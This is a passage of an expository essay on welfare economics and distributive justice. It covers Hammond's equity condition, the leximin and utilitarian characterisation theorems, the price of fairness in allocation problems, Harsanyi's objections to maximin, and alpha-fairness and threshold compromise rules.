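Applying the same φ to everyone preserves who is better off than whom, but it can change which of two gains is larger. A ranking that meets the last condition therefore can't depend on the sizes of gains and losses.

### Hammond's equity condition

The economist Peter Hammond proposed a condition for conflicts between two people. Suppose only persons i and j have different amounts in a and b, and

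bᵢ < aᵢ < aⱼ < bⱼ.

Suppose person i is worse off than person j in both vectors, but i is better off in a than in b and j is better off in b than in a. Hammond's condition then requires a ≽ b, so the worse-off person's preference prevails. d'Aspremont and Gevers use a stricter version that requires a ≻ b, and they call the idea behind it extremist. The sizes of the gain and the loss don't matter. As Sen points out, a condition of this kind favours (3, 2) over (10, 1) just as it favours (3, 2) over (4, 1).

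D'Aspremont and Gevers prove in their Theorem 5 that independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and the strict equity condition characterise leximin. The theorem requires neither separability nor any assumption about what the planner can compare. They credit the argument to Hammond, who acknowledged a debt to the philosopher Steven Strasnick. D'Aspremont later proved that Hammond's weaker version of the equity condition is enough.

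Leximin meets the condition. Below the level bᵢ, the same people have the same amounts in a and b. At bᵢ, b has one more person (person i) than a, so a ranks higher by the counting test.

### The proof for two people

Sen first proves the converse for a society of two, where the proof is very short. The version here uses vectors a and b. Anonymity allows us to sort their entries, so let a₁ ≤ a₂ and b₁ ≤ b₂.

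1. If the sorted vectors are the same, a and b tie by anonymity.
2. If a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂, strong Pareto gives a ≻ b.
3. If a₁ > b₁ and a₂ ≥ b₂, strong Pareto again gives a ≻ b.
4. If a₁ > b₁ and a₂ < b₂, choose a vector c with b₁ < c₁ < c₂ < a₁. Since c₂ is also less than b₂, Hammond's condition gives c ≽ b. Both entries of a are larger than both entries of c, so strong Pareto gives a ≻ c. By transitivity, a ≻ b.

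These cases, and the same ones with a and b exchanged, cover every possibility, and the result always agrees with leximin. For (2, 3) and (1, 10), let c = (1.3, 1.6). By Hammond's condition, c ranks at least as high as (1, 10), and (2, 3) is better than c for both people, so (2, 3) ranks higher than (1, 10). Applying the condition directly would show only that (2, 3) ranks at least as high. Using c also covers pairs such as (2, 2) and (1, 10), where the condition doesn't apply directly because the two people are equal in (2, 2).

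### From one loser to any number

Hammond's condition gives one person priority over one other. It might seem to leave open what should happen when a gain to the worst-off person costs many people a great deal. But it doesn't, as a chain of four allocations shows:

1. (1, 10, 10) ranks below (1.3, 2.9, 10). Only persons 1 and 2 are affected, and person 1 is the worse off of the two in both.
2. (1.3, 2.9, 10) ranks below (1.6, 2.9, 2.9). Only persons 1 and 3 are affected, and person 1 is again the worse off.
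3. (1.6, 2.9, 2.9) ranks below (2, 3, 3), which is better for everyone.

By transitivity, (1, 10, 10) ranks below (2, 3, 3). Person 1 gains 1 unit, the other two lose 7 each, and the gain still prevails. (With Hammond's weaker version, the first two links say only "no higher than", but the third makes the conclusion strict.)

The chain works for any number of losers because each link only has to give person 1 a tiny gain. If a million other people start at 10, we can divide person 1's gain into a million and one equal parts. Each of the first million links gives person 1 one part and lowers one other person from 10 to 2.9. Person 1 then has slightly less than 2 and everyone else has 2.9, so the final link, to (2, 3, …, 3), makes everyone better off.

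The same method completes the proof of the theorem. Suppose leximin ranks a above b, and their sorted vectors first differ at position k. We leave the first k − 1 people unchanged. Starting from b, we raise the person at position k in small steps towards aₖ. In each step we also lower one person further up who has more in b than in a, to a level just below aₖ. After we have lowered all such people, nobody has more than in a and the person at position k has less, so strong Pareto ranks a above the result.

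Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, proved that a ranking that follows leximin whenever only two people are affected must follow it however many are affected. This rules out a natural compromise, in which one worse-off person has priority over one better-off person but not over a million. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that weaker notions of equity also extend from pairs to whole societies. Utilitarianism extends in the same way, since d'Aspremont proves that a ranking that maximises the total whenever two people are affected maximises it for any number. Leximin differs in that its pairwise rule ignores the size of gains and losses, so large losses to any number of people who remain better off cannot outweigh a small gain to one worse-off person.

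### Comparing levels but not gains

Theorem 7 in d'Aspremont and Gevers derives leximin without assuming Hammond's condition. It keeps independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, and adds separability, comparability of levels only, and minimal equity, which requires only that the ranking not be leximax.

Suppose a ranking that meets these conditions puts (2, 3) above (1, 10) when nobody else is affected.

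1. Some strictly increasing function takes 1, 2, 3 and 10 to 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 1,000. Since only levels count, (1.01, 1.02) ranks above (1, 1,000). In the same way we can reach any other four numbers in increasing order.
2. Anonymity extends this verdict to every pair of people. Separability extends it to every combination of amounts that the unaffected people might have.
3. The worse-off person therefore wins every conflict of the kind Hammond describes. By Theorem 5, the ranking is leximin.

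If the ranking had placed (1, 10) above (2, 3), the better-off person would win every such conflict and the ranking would be leximax, which the last condition excludes. The two cannot tie either. If they did, then by steps 1 and 2 (1.5, 3) would also tie with (1, 10), and therefore with (2, 3), which would violate strong Pareto.

The theorem therefore derives absolute priority for the worse-off from a single case in which the worse-off person's preference prevails. This result depends mainly on the assumption that levels can be compared but differences cannot. The assumption rules out a combination of rankings that someone might well hold: (2, 3) above (1, 10), because a loss of 7 units is tolerable, and (1, 1,000) above (1.01, 1.02), because a loss of 998.98 units is not.

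Separability plays a smaller but necessary part. According to d'Aspremont, strong Pareto, anonymity and comparability of levels imply only that one position in the sorted vector decides the ranking whenever the two vectors differ there. That position could be the lowest, the middle or the highest. For three people, ranking by the middle entry puts (2, 3, 0) above (1, 10, 0), because the middle entries are 2 and 1. It also puts (1, 10, 20) above (2, 3, 20), because the middle entries are now 10 and 3. The third person has the same amount in both options each time, yet changing that amount from 0 to 20 reverses the ranking, which separability forbids.

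### Comparing gains but not levels

Utilitarianism follows from the opposite assumption, under which the planner can compare gains but not levels. The ranking then has to stay the same when we add a separate constant to each person's utility, or multiply everyone's by the same positive number. For any constants k₁, …, kₙ and any m > 0,

a ≽ b exactly when (k₁ + m a₁, …, kₙ + m aₙ) ≽ (k₁ + m b₁, …, kₙ + m bₙ).

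d'Aspremont and Gevers show, adapting a proof by the mathematician John Milnor, that this condition, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity characterise the ranking by total utility. For example, take (1, 10) and (5, 6), which both total 11. Subtracting 1 from the first person's utility and 6 from the second's turns them into (0, 4) and (4, 0), which tie by anonymity. So (1, 10) and (5, 6) tie as well. For longer vectors with equal totals, we sort both, subtract the smaller of the two entries at each position, and repeat until only zeros remain. Strong Pareto then puts any vector with a larger total higher.

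The table shows how the result changes with the comparisons that are possible. Independence and strong Pareto hold in every row.

| What the planner can compare | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Further conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither levels nor gains | a different increasing function for each person | none | one person's preferences always decide |
| Levels only | the same increasing function for everyone | anonymity, separability, not leximax | leximin |
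| Gains only | separate constants, a common positive factor | anonymity | utilitarianism |
| Both | a common constant, a common positive factor | anonymity, separability, not leximax, at least three people | leximin, or utilitarianism except perhaps for ties |

The first row is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. It makes one named person a dictator, which conflicts with anonymity. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe leximin in similar terms, but with a position as the dictator instead of a person.

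Utilitarianism also satisfies separability and is not leximax. The conditions for leximin and utilitarianism therefore differ only in what the planner can compare, which d'Aspremont calls a "disturbing conclusion". People who argue about the two theories usually think they disagree about what matters rather than what anyone can measure.

D'Aspremont and Gevers reject the argument that leximin is preferable because levels are easier to find out than gains. In their view, once we allow comparisons between people at all, this difference in difficulty is illusory, and the only natural assumption is that we can compare both levels and gains. They left open which rankings would then remain. Robert Deschamps and Gevers answered this question in 1978, and their result is in the last row of the table. According to d'Aspremont, Eric Maskin showed that adding continuity leaves only utilitarianism.

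That row forces a choice between two extremes only if separability is required. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, regards separability as the least legitimate of the conditions and shows that dropping it allows many intermediate rankings. One example, which d'Aspremont takes from Kevin Roberts, uses a weighted average of the mean and the smallest entry. With equal weights, (1, 10, 10) scores (7 + 1)/2 = 4 and (2, 3, 3) scores about 2.3, so the large losses outweigh the small gain. But (4, 5, 5) scores about 4.3 and ranks above (1, 10, 10), although its total is only 14, compared with 21.

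This ranking violates separability. It puts (4, 5, 10) above (1, 9, 10) but (1, 9, 0) above (4, 5, 0), although the third person is unaffected in each pair. A plausible reason for the switch is that only the first choice affects the worst-off person in society. In the second pair the third person is worst off either way, so extra concern for the worst off gives neither of the other two a special claim. Anyone who finds this reasonable has a reason to reject separability, and with it Theorem 7.

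### Which premise should a critic reject?

The conclusion of Theorem 5 is harder to avoid, because the theorem does not assume separability. A critic who thinks that (1, 10, 10) is better than (2, 3, 3) has to reject some part of the chain. The chain does not use anonymity, since everyone keeps their own place throughout. It uses strong Pareto only in the last step, where everybody gains, and few would object to that. Rejecting transitivity would break the chain but leave the critic with a cycle.

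The argument requires only that we can rank the intermediate allocations, not that anyone could bring them about. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, defends a similar assumption on the same ground.

The remaining condition is Hammond's, which a critic can reject in two ways. Sen finds priority for the worse-off person appealing in a society of two, at least when nobody can compare gains, but thinks the problem arises when this priority is extended to larger societies. On this view, (1.3, 2.9) can be better than (1, 10) for two people without (1.3, 2.9, 10) being better than (1, 10, 10). The critic then has to explain why adding a third person who has 10 either way can change the ranking.

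The more direct course is to reject the condition even for two people, because it ignores how much each of them gains or loses. Sen concedes that this objection weakens as our notion of differences in welfare becomes less clear. But for quantities such as income or connection speed, differences are as easy to measure as levels. We may still be uncertain how much a unit matters to each person, but that seems a reason to give the size of gains and losses less weight rather than ignore it.

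Another objection to Hammond's condition is that every ranking that satisfies both it and strong Pareto is discontinuous, as leximin is. Sakamoto notes that the two conditions together rank (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 3) for every ε between 0 and 1, but rank (1, 2) below (1, 3).

Even if we reject Hammond's condition, other arguments for prioritizing the worst off remain. Barrett discusses one by Tungodden and Vallentyne, who derive maximin from equality. They assume that when neither of two distributions dominates the other, even after rearranging people's places, the more equal one is more just. Then (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) is more just than (1, 10, 10) because it is perfectly equal. Since (2, 3, 3) is better for everyone than (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), it is also more just than (1, 10, 10).

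Barrett replies that the premise about equality conflicts with maximin, the principle it is supposed to support. The distribution (1.99, 2.01, 2.01, 2.01, 2.01) is surely more equal than (2, 2, 100, 1,000, 10,000), so the premise makes it more just. But maximin ranks the second higher because its smallest share is 2 rather than 1.99. This reply defeats the argument from equality unless someone can explain why the first distribution is not more equal. It does not show that Hammond's condition is inconsistent, since leximin meets that condition.

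Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) give a different argument in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*. They consider the principle that a tiny gain to each of any number of well-off people cannot justify a much larger loss to the worst-off person. They prove that this principle implies maximin, given replication invariance, which means that rankings stay the same when we replace each person with the same number of copies.

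A simple case shows how copying can have this effect. Suppose a gain of 1 to a worst-off person is worth a loss of 0.01 to each of any number of well-off people. Now suppose we make 1,000 copies of the society, give 1 unit to one of the 1,000 worst-off people while each well-off person loses 0.01, and then spread that unit evenly among all 1,000. If spreading the unit is no worse, a gain of 0.001 to each worst-off person is worth a loss of 0.01 to each well-off person, and by replication invariance the same holds in the original society. After 100 repetitions, the worst-off person has gained 0.1 and each well-off person has lost 1. With more copies, the gain can be as small as we like. To avoid this result, a critic has to deny that spreading the unit is no worse, reject replication invariance, or accept that enough tiny gains to the well-off can outweigh a large loss to the worst off.

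## How much can others lose for the sake of the worst-off?

Pareto-optimality means that nobody could have more unless somebody else had less, but it doesn't limit how much more one person could have if another had less. Suppose the only feasible allocations are (2, 2) and (1, M), where M is larger than 2. Both are Pareto-optimal, and (2, 2) is max-min fair whether M is 3 or a million. Choosing (2, 2) over (1, M) gives the first person one more unit and the second person M − 2 fewer.

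Under leximin, the person who gains need not be the worst-off. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, discusses a proposal to use leximin in health care and compares (6, 6, 2) with (55, 5, 2). The third person has 2 either way, but (6, 6, 2) ranks higher under leximin because its second-lowest entry is 6 instead of 5. The first person loses 49 units so that the second can gain 1, and the total falls from 62 to 14.

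### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure such losses as a share of the largest possible total. If S is the largest total utility that any feasible allocation provides, and F is the total under the fair allocation, the price of fairness is

(S − F)/S.

In Gibson's example this is 48/62, or about 77%.

Even with two people, the price can be close to 100% if one of them is much better at using the resource. Suppose the whole resource is worth 1 unit to the first person and 1,000 to the second, and they can divide it in any proportion. Max-min fairness gives each of them about 0.999, a total of just under 2, when 1,000 was possible. Bertsimas and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that everyone has the same highest achievable utility, which we can set to 1. They also assume that utilities are non-negative and that the set of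 feasible utilities is convex and compact. The price of max-min fairness for n people is then at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

For two people this is only 11%, but it approaches 100% as n grows. The bound follows from averaging feasible allocations:

1. Let z be an allocation with the largest total, S. For each person i, there is also a feasible allocation in which i has 1.
2. Let w = 1/(n − S + 1). Give z a weight of w, and give the allocation in which i has 1 a weight of w(1 − zᵢ). The weights add up to w + w(n − S) = 1, so the average is feasible.
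3. In this average, person i has at least w × zᵢ + w(1 − zᵢ) = w. It is therefore feasible for everyone to have at least w.
4. The max-min fair allocation makes the smallest entry as large as possible, so it also gives everyone at least w. Its total F is at least n/(n − S + 1).
5. The share of the largest total that remains, F/S, is at least n divided by S(n − S + 1). That product is largest when S = (n + 1)/2, where it equals (n + 1)²/4. So F/S is at least 4n/(n + 1)².

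A network with nine data flows reaches the bound. Five links in a row can each carry 1 unit. Five short flows use one link each, and four long flows use all five links, so every link carries one short flow and four long ones. The max-min fair rate is 1/5 for every flow, for a total of 1.8. Stopping the long flows would let each short flow have 1, for a total of 5. The price of fairness is therefore 3.2/5, or 64%, as the formula gives for n = 9. With 50 links, 50 short flows and 49 long ones, the price is 96%.

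Bertsimas and colleagues also study proportional fairness, which compares percentage changes. An allocation x with positive entries is proportionally fair if, for every feasible y, the sum of (yᵢ − xᵢ)/xᵢ over all people is zero or less. On a convex set, this is the allocation with the largest product of utilities. In the nine-flow network, each short flow gets 5/9 and each long flow gets 1/9. Taking 0.01 from a long flow would lower its rate by 9% and raise the rates of five short flows by 1.8% each, so the percentage changes sum to zero. The total is about 3.2, which is 36% below the largest possible total, compared with 64% below under max-min fairness.

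Under the same assumptions, the price of proportional fairness is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n. This bound also approaches 100%, but more slowly:

| People | Largest price of max-min fairness | Largest price of proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 9 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 98% |

These are worst cases, and the fair allocation often reduces the total by much less. It loses nothing for the two flows with limits of 7, 3 and 8, because (5, 3) already has the largest possible total. Even a large loss is not always a reason to reject the fair allocation. In the nine-flow network, for example, reaching the largest total requires cutting off four flows completely.

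An example from Sen raises a further doubt about using total utility as the benchmark. A disabled person gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. Suppose the other person's utility is the square root of their income, and the two share 10 units of income. Total utility is largest when the disabled person gets 2 units and the other person gets 8. Leximin gives the disabled person 8 and the other person 2, which makes their utilities equal. The price of fairness is 20%, but avoiding it would mean giving less income to the person who is already worse off.

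### Harsanyi's cases

The economist John Harsanyi thought that absolute priority for the worst-off was plainly wrong. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes three cases in which a large benefit to one person competes with a small benefit to someone worse off:

- Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer.
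- A society can spend its spare resources on teaching higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person who longs to learn it, or on training a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces.
- A very expensive treatment would slightly help one disabled person, but paying for it would deprive some of the most brilliant people of higher education.

According to Harsanyi, the difference principle always favours the worse-off person, while utilitarianism and common sense favour the larger benefit. In the third case, the principle's verdict does not depend on how many students lose their education or how much they wanted it.

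Sen's general objection is that leximin ignores "how much" people gain or lose and "how many" of them there are, so the worst-off person's interests can override those of a billion others. The chain of pairwise comparisons in the previous section shows that someone who ignores the size of gains and losses can't easily avoid ignoring the number of people too. But Sen also uses his example of the disabled person to object to utilitarianism, which considers the size of gains but ignores how badly off people already are.

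Rawls accepted that his principle has consequences like these and defended them by appeal to Kant's rule that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. On this view, denying someone a benefit because others would get more from it treats that person as a means. Harsanyi replies that we use someone as a means when we use their body or abilities for other people's purposes, and that giving a scarce drug to another patient doesn't do this. If refusing the cancer patient did count as using them, so would letting the healthy patient die to give the cancer patient a few extra months. This reply seems right, because Kant's rule doesn't determine which of two people with no prior claim to a drug should get it.

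### Institutions, primary goods and the baseline

Rawls replied to these cases that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't apply to a doctor's choice of patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". We can replace the two patients with several hundred thousand and ask how a country should divide its medical budget, and no particular number of people could mark the point where one morality replaces another.

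That is a good answer if Rawls meant only that the cases are small. But his principle also differs in comparing people's prospects over a whole life. Suppose the antibiotic gives an otherwise healthy patient 40 more years and a cancer patient half a year, and that everyone is equally likely to end up as either. A policy of treating the patient who benefits more then gives each person an average of 20 more years, and the opposite policy gives three months. Applied to prospects, the difference principle gives the same answer as Harsanyi about the drug. This reasoning doesn't resolve the case of people who are disabled from birth, since their prospects are lower from the start.

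Rawls can also reply that Harsanyi is measuring the wrong thing. The difference principle compares income, wealth and the powers of office, so poor health or low satisfaction gives nobody a claim under it. Sen sees an advantage in this. Leximin applied to utilities would give extra income to people who need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer, and the difference principle would not. But the difference principle would give nothing extra to the disabled person in his example either, who would get 5 of the 10 units. Rawls thought that such hard cases could distort our moral judgment. Sen answers that leaving them out may guarantee the opposite mistake, and that differences in health, climate and body size affect what nearly everyone needs.

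Even if the numbers are incomes, the size of others' losses makes no difference to leximin, which still ranks (13.01, 13.02) above (13, 1,000). Rawls would expect taxation to prevent such a choice, just as he expected it to prevent ties. Harsanyi's cases are harder to dismiss in this way because taxation can't transfer mathematical talent or good health. He reports that Arrow expected maximin and utilitarianism to have similar consequences in practice, and thought maximin would be unacceptable in a world where they differed. Harsanyi agrees that it would be unacceptable in such a world, but believes that we live in one. Even so, he recommends maximin as an approximation in studies of income tax, because it requires few comparisons of people's utilities.

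Many people could lose if the difference principle governed saving for the future. Harsanyi argues that if technology will make later generations richer anyway, the principle forbids the present generation to save anything for them, since that would transfer resources from the poor to the rich. Rawls avoided this result by treating savings separately and assuming that people care about their descendants. Utilitarianism could instead require too much saving. Frank Ramsey calculated in 1928 that it could require a society to save more than half its income, though Harsanyi thinks Ramsey overestimated how much future people would benefit.

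In another of Harsanyi's examples, someone in New York has to choose between a dull job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which requires a flight that might crash. Maximin forbids the flight however small the risk. Since Rawls separates the rule for choices under uncertainty from the criterion of justice, the example counts only against arguments that derive one from the other. In Harsanyi's own version of the original position, each person has an equal chance of being in each place in society. People who maximise their expected utility then choose the society with the highest average utility. If there are equally many workers and entrepreneurs and the numbers are utilities, they prefer (11, 30), with an average of 20.5, to (13, 20), with an average of 16.5.

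At (13, 20), the entrepreneurs have 10 less than at (11, 30) but 10 more than under the equal division (10, 10), so whether they lose anything depends on the baseline. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls's later defence of the principle starts from an equal division of income and wealth, because starting from an unjust society would let past injustices affect people's bargaining power. Compared with equal division, nobody loses, since max-min fairness never leaves anyone below a feasible equal division. The better off may still ask why they should measure their losses from equality when a different arrangement would give them much more.

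### Do egalitarians have to accept leximin?

Many people who favour equality think that the worst-off should have some priority, but not absolute priority. Tungodden (2000), in *Egalitarianism*, distinguishes two versions of this view. One never gives the worse-off absolute priority. The other, which he explores, does so in some cases but not all.

Tungodden shows that letting the worst-off override only the best-off, a natural way to limit their priority, is closely linked to leximin. He argues that the condition he uses to express this idea is too strong for every plausible egalitarian view. In a simple version, any gain to the worst-off person justifies any loss to whoever is currently best off, as long as the loser remains better off than the gainer. Then (1.3, 5, 4) ranks above (1, 5, 100), and (1.6, 2.9, 4) ranks above (1.3, 5, 4), because the second person has become the best-off.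 Since (2, 3, 100) is better for everyone than (1.6, 2.9, 4), it also ranks above (1, 5, 100). The middle person therefore loses 2 units so that the worst-off can gain 1, although the principle seemed to protect the middle.

Barrett objects that maximin doesn't balance equality against efficiency. It ranks (9, 9, 99, 999) above the much more equal (8, 10, 10, 10), as with the pair in the earlier reply to Tungodden and Vallentyne. Barrett also proves that such pairs exist under every reasonable conception of equality, whether based on absolute gaps between people, ratios, or both.

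Nearly all economists who study inequality accept that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person makes a distribution more equal if the giver still has at least as much as the receiver afterwards. We can use this principle to check the claim for this pair.

1. Multiply (8, 10, 10, 10) by about 29.4, which gives (235, 294, 294, 294) after rounding. Both allocations now have the same total, apart from rounding.
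2. Starting from (9, 9, 99, 999), the richest person can bring the others up to 235, 294 and 294 and still have 294. Each transfer makes the distribution more equal.
3. Multiplying every entry by the same number leaves ratios unchanged and widens absolute gaps. So (8, 10, 10, 10) is at least as equal as its multiplied version, and more equal than (9, 9, 99, 999).

According to Barrett, the known proofs of maximin, including those based on Hammond's condition, therefore either need a premise about equality that conflicts with maximin or have no connection with equality. He leaves open whether a concern other than equality can support maximin. One candidate is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how that person compares with others. But this view doesn't specify how much more the benefit matters, so it also allows rules that give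 the worst-off less than absolute priority.

### Choosing how much priority to give

Alpha-fairness is a family of such rules. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, examine how to choose among them. For positive entries and a number α ≥ 0, the rule maximises

- x₁^(1−α)/(1−α) + … + xₙ^(1−α)/(1−α) if α is not 1
- ln x₁ + … + ln xₙ if α = 1.

A small gain to someone who has x counts in proportion to x^(−α). If one person has twice as much as another, a small gain to the richer person counts as much as an equal gain to the poorer person when α = 0, half as much when α = 1 and a quarter as much when α = 2. The rule maximises the total at α = 0 and gives proportional fairness at α = 1. On convex, compact sets, the rule approaches max-min fairness as α grows without limit.

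The choice between (2, 9) and (3, 4) changes along the way:

| α | Score of (2, 9) | Score of (3, 4) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 3 + 4 = 7 | (2, 9) |
| 1 | ln 2 + ln 9 ≈ 2.89 | ln 3 + ln 4 ≈ 2.48 | (2, 9) |
| 2 | −1/2 − 1/9 ≈ −0.61 | −1/3 − 1/4 ≈ −0.58 | (3, 4) |
| towards infinity | smallest entry 2 | smallest entry 3 | (3, 4) |

The switch happens at about α = 1.79. In the nine-flow network, the price of fairness rises from 0 at α = 0 to 36% at α = 1, 51% at α = 2 and 64% as α → ∞.

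At α = 2, the size of the second person's loss still matters. If the second person could have 12 instead of 9, the two options would tie, and with anything above 12 the rule would select the option that gives the first person only 2. At α = 3, the score is minus half the sum of 1/xᵢ², and no amount for the second person can make up for the first person's drop from 3 to 2. The number of people who lose still matters, however. The rule ranks (3, 4, 4) above (2, 100, 100), but with a third such person it ranks (2, 100, 100, 100) above (3, 4, 4, 4).

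These scores depend on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every entry changes the original options to (12, 19) and (13, 14), and at α = 2 the rule now selects (12, 19). Leximin still selects (13, 14). Anyone who uses alpha-fairness therefore needs a meaningful zero point as well as a value for α.

Threshold rules use a gap, Δ, to set the compromise. Violet Chen and John Hooker describe two kinds in their survey of fairness in optimisation. The first gives priority to the worse-off person until others would lose too much. For two people, it scores an allocation by its total if the gap between them is at least Δ, and otherwise by twice the smaller entry plus Δ. Adding Δ keeps the score from jumping at the threshold. With Δ = 3, (2, 9) scores 11 and (3, 4) scores 9. With Δ = 6, (2, 9) still scores 11 but (3, 4) scores 12, so the rule selects (3, 4).

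The second kind of rule maximises the total until inequality becomes too great. It counts each person's utility only up to Δ above the worst-off person's level, like the fixed-distance rule that Tungodden and Vallentyne considered. With Δ = 2, (2, 9) counts as 2 + 4 = 6 and (3, 4) as 7, so the rule selects (3, 4). With Δ = 6, (2, 9) counts as 2 + 8 = 10 and (3, 4) still counts as 7, so the rule selects (2, 9). A larger Δ therefore favours the total under this rule, whereas it favours the worst-off under the first.

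Both rules can produce the same kind of tie as maximin. The first gives (3, 4) and (3, 5) the same score when Δ = 6, and the second gives (2, 9) and (2, 12) the same score when Δ = 2. Each rule needs a tie-break to guarantee a Pareto-optimal result. Alpha-fairness doesn't need one, because for any finite α its score rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses.
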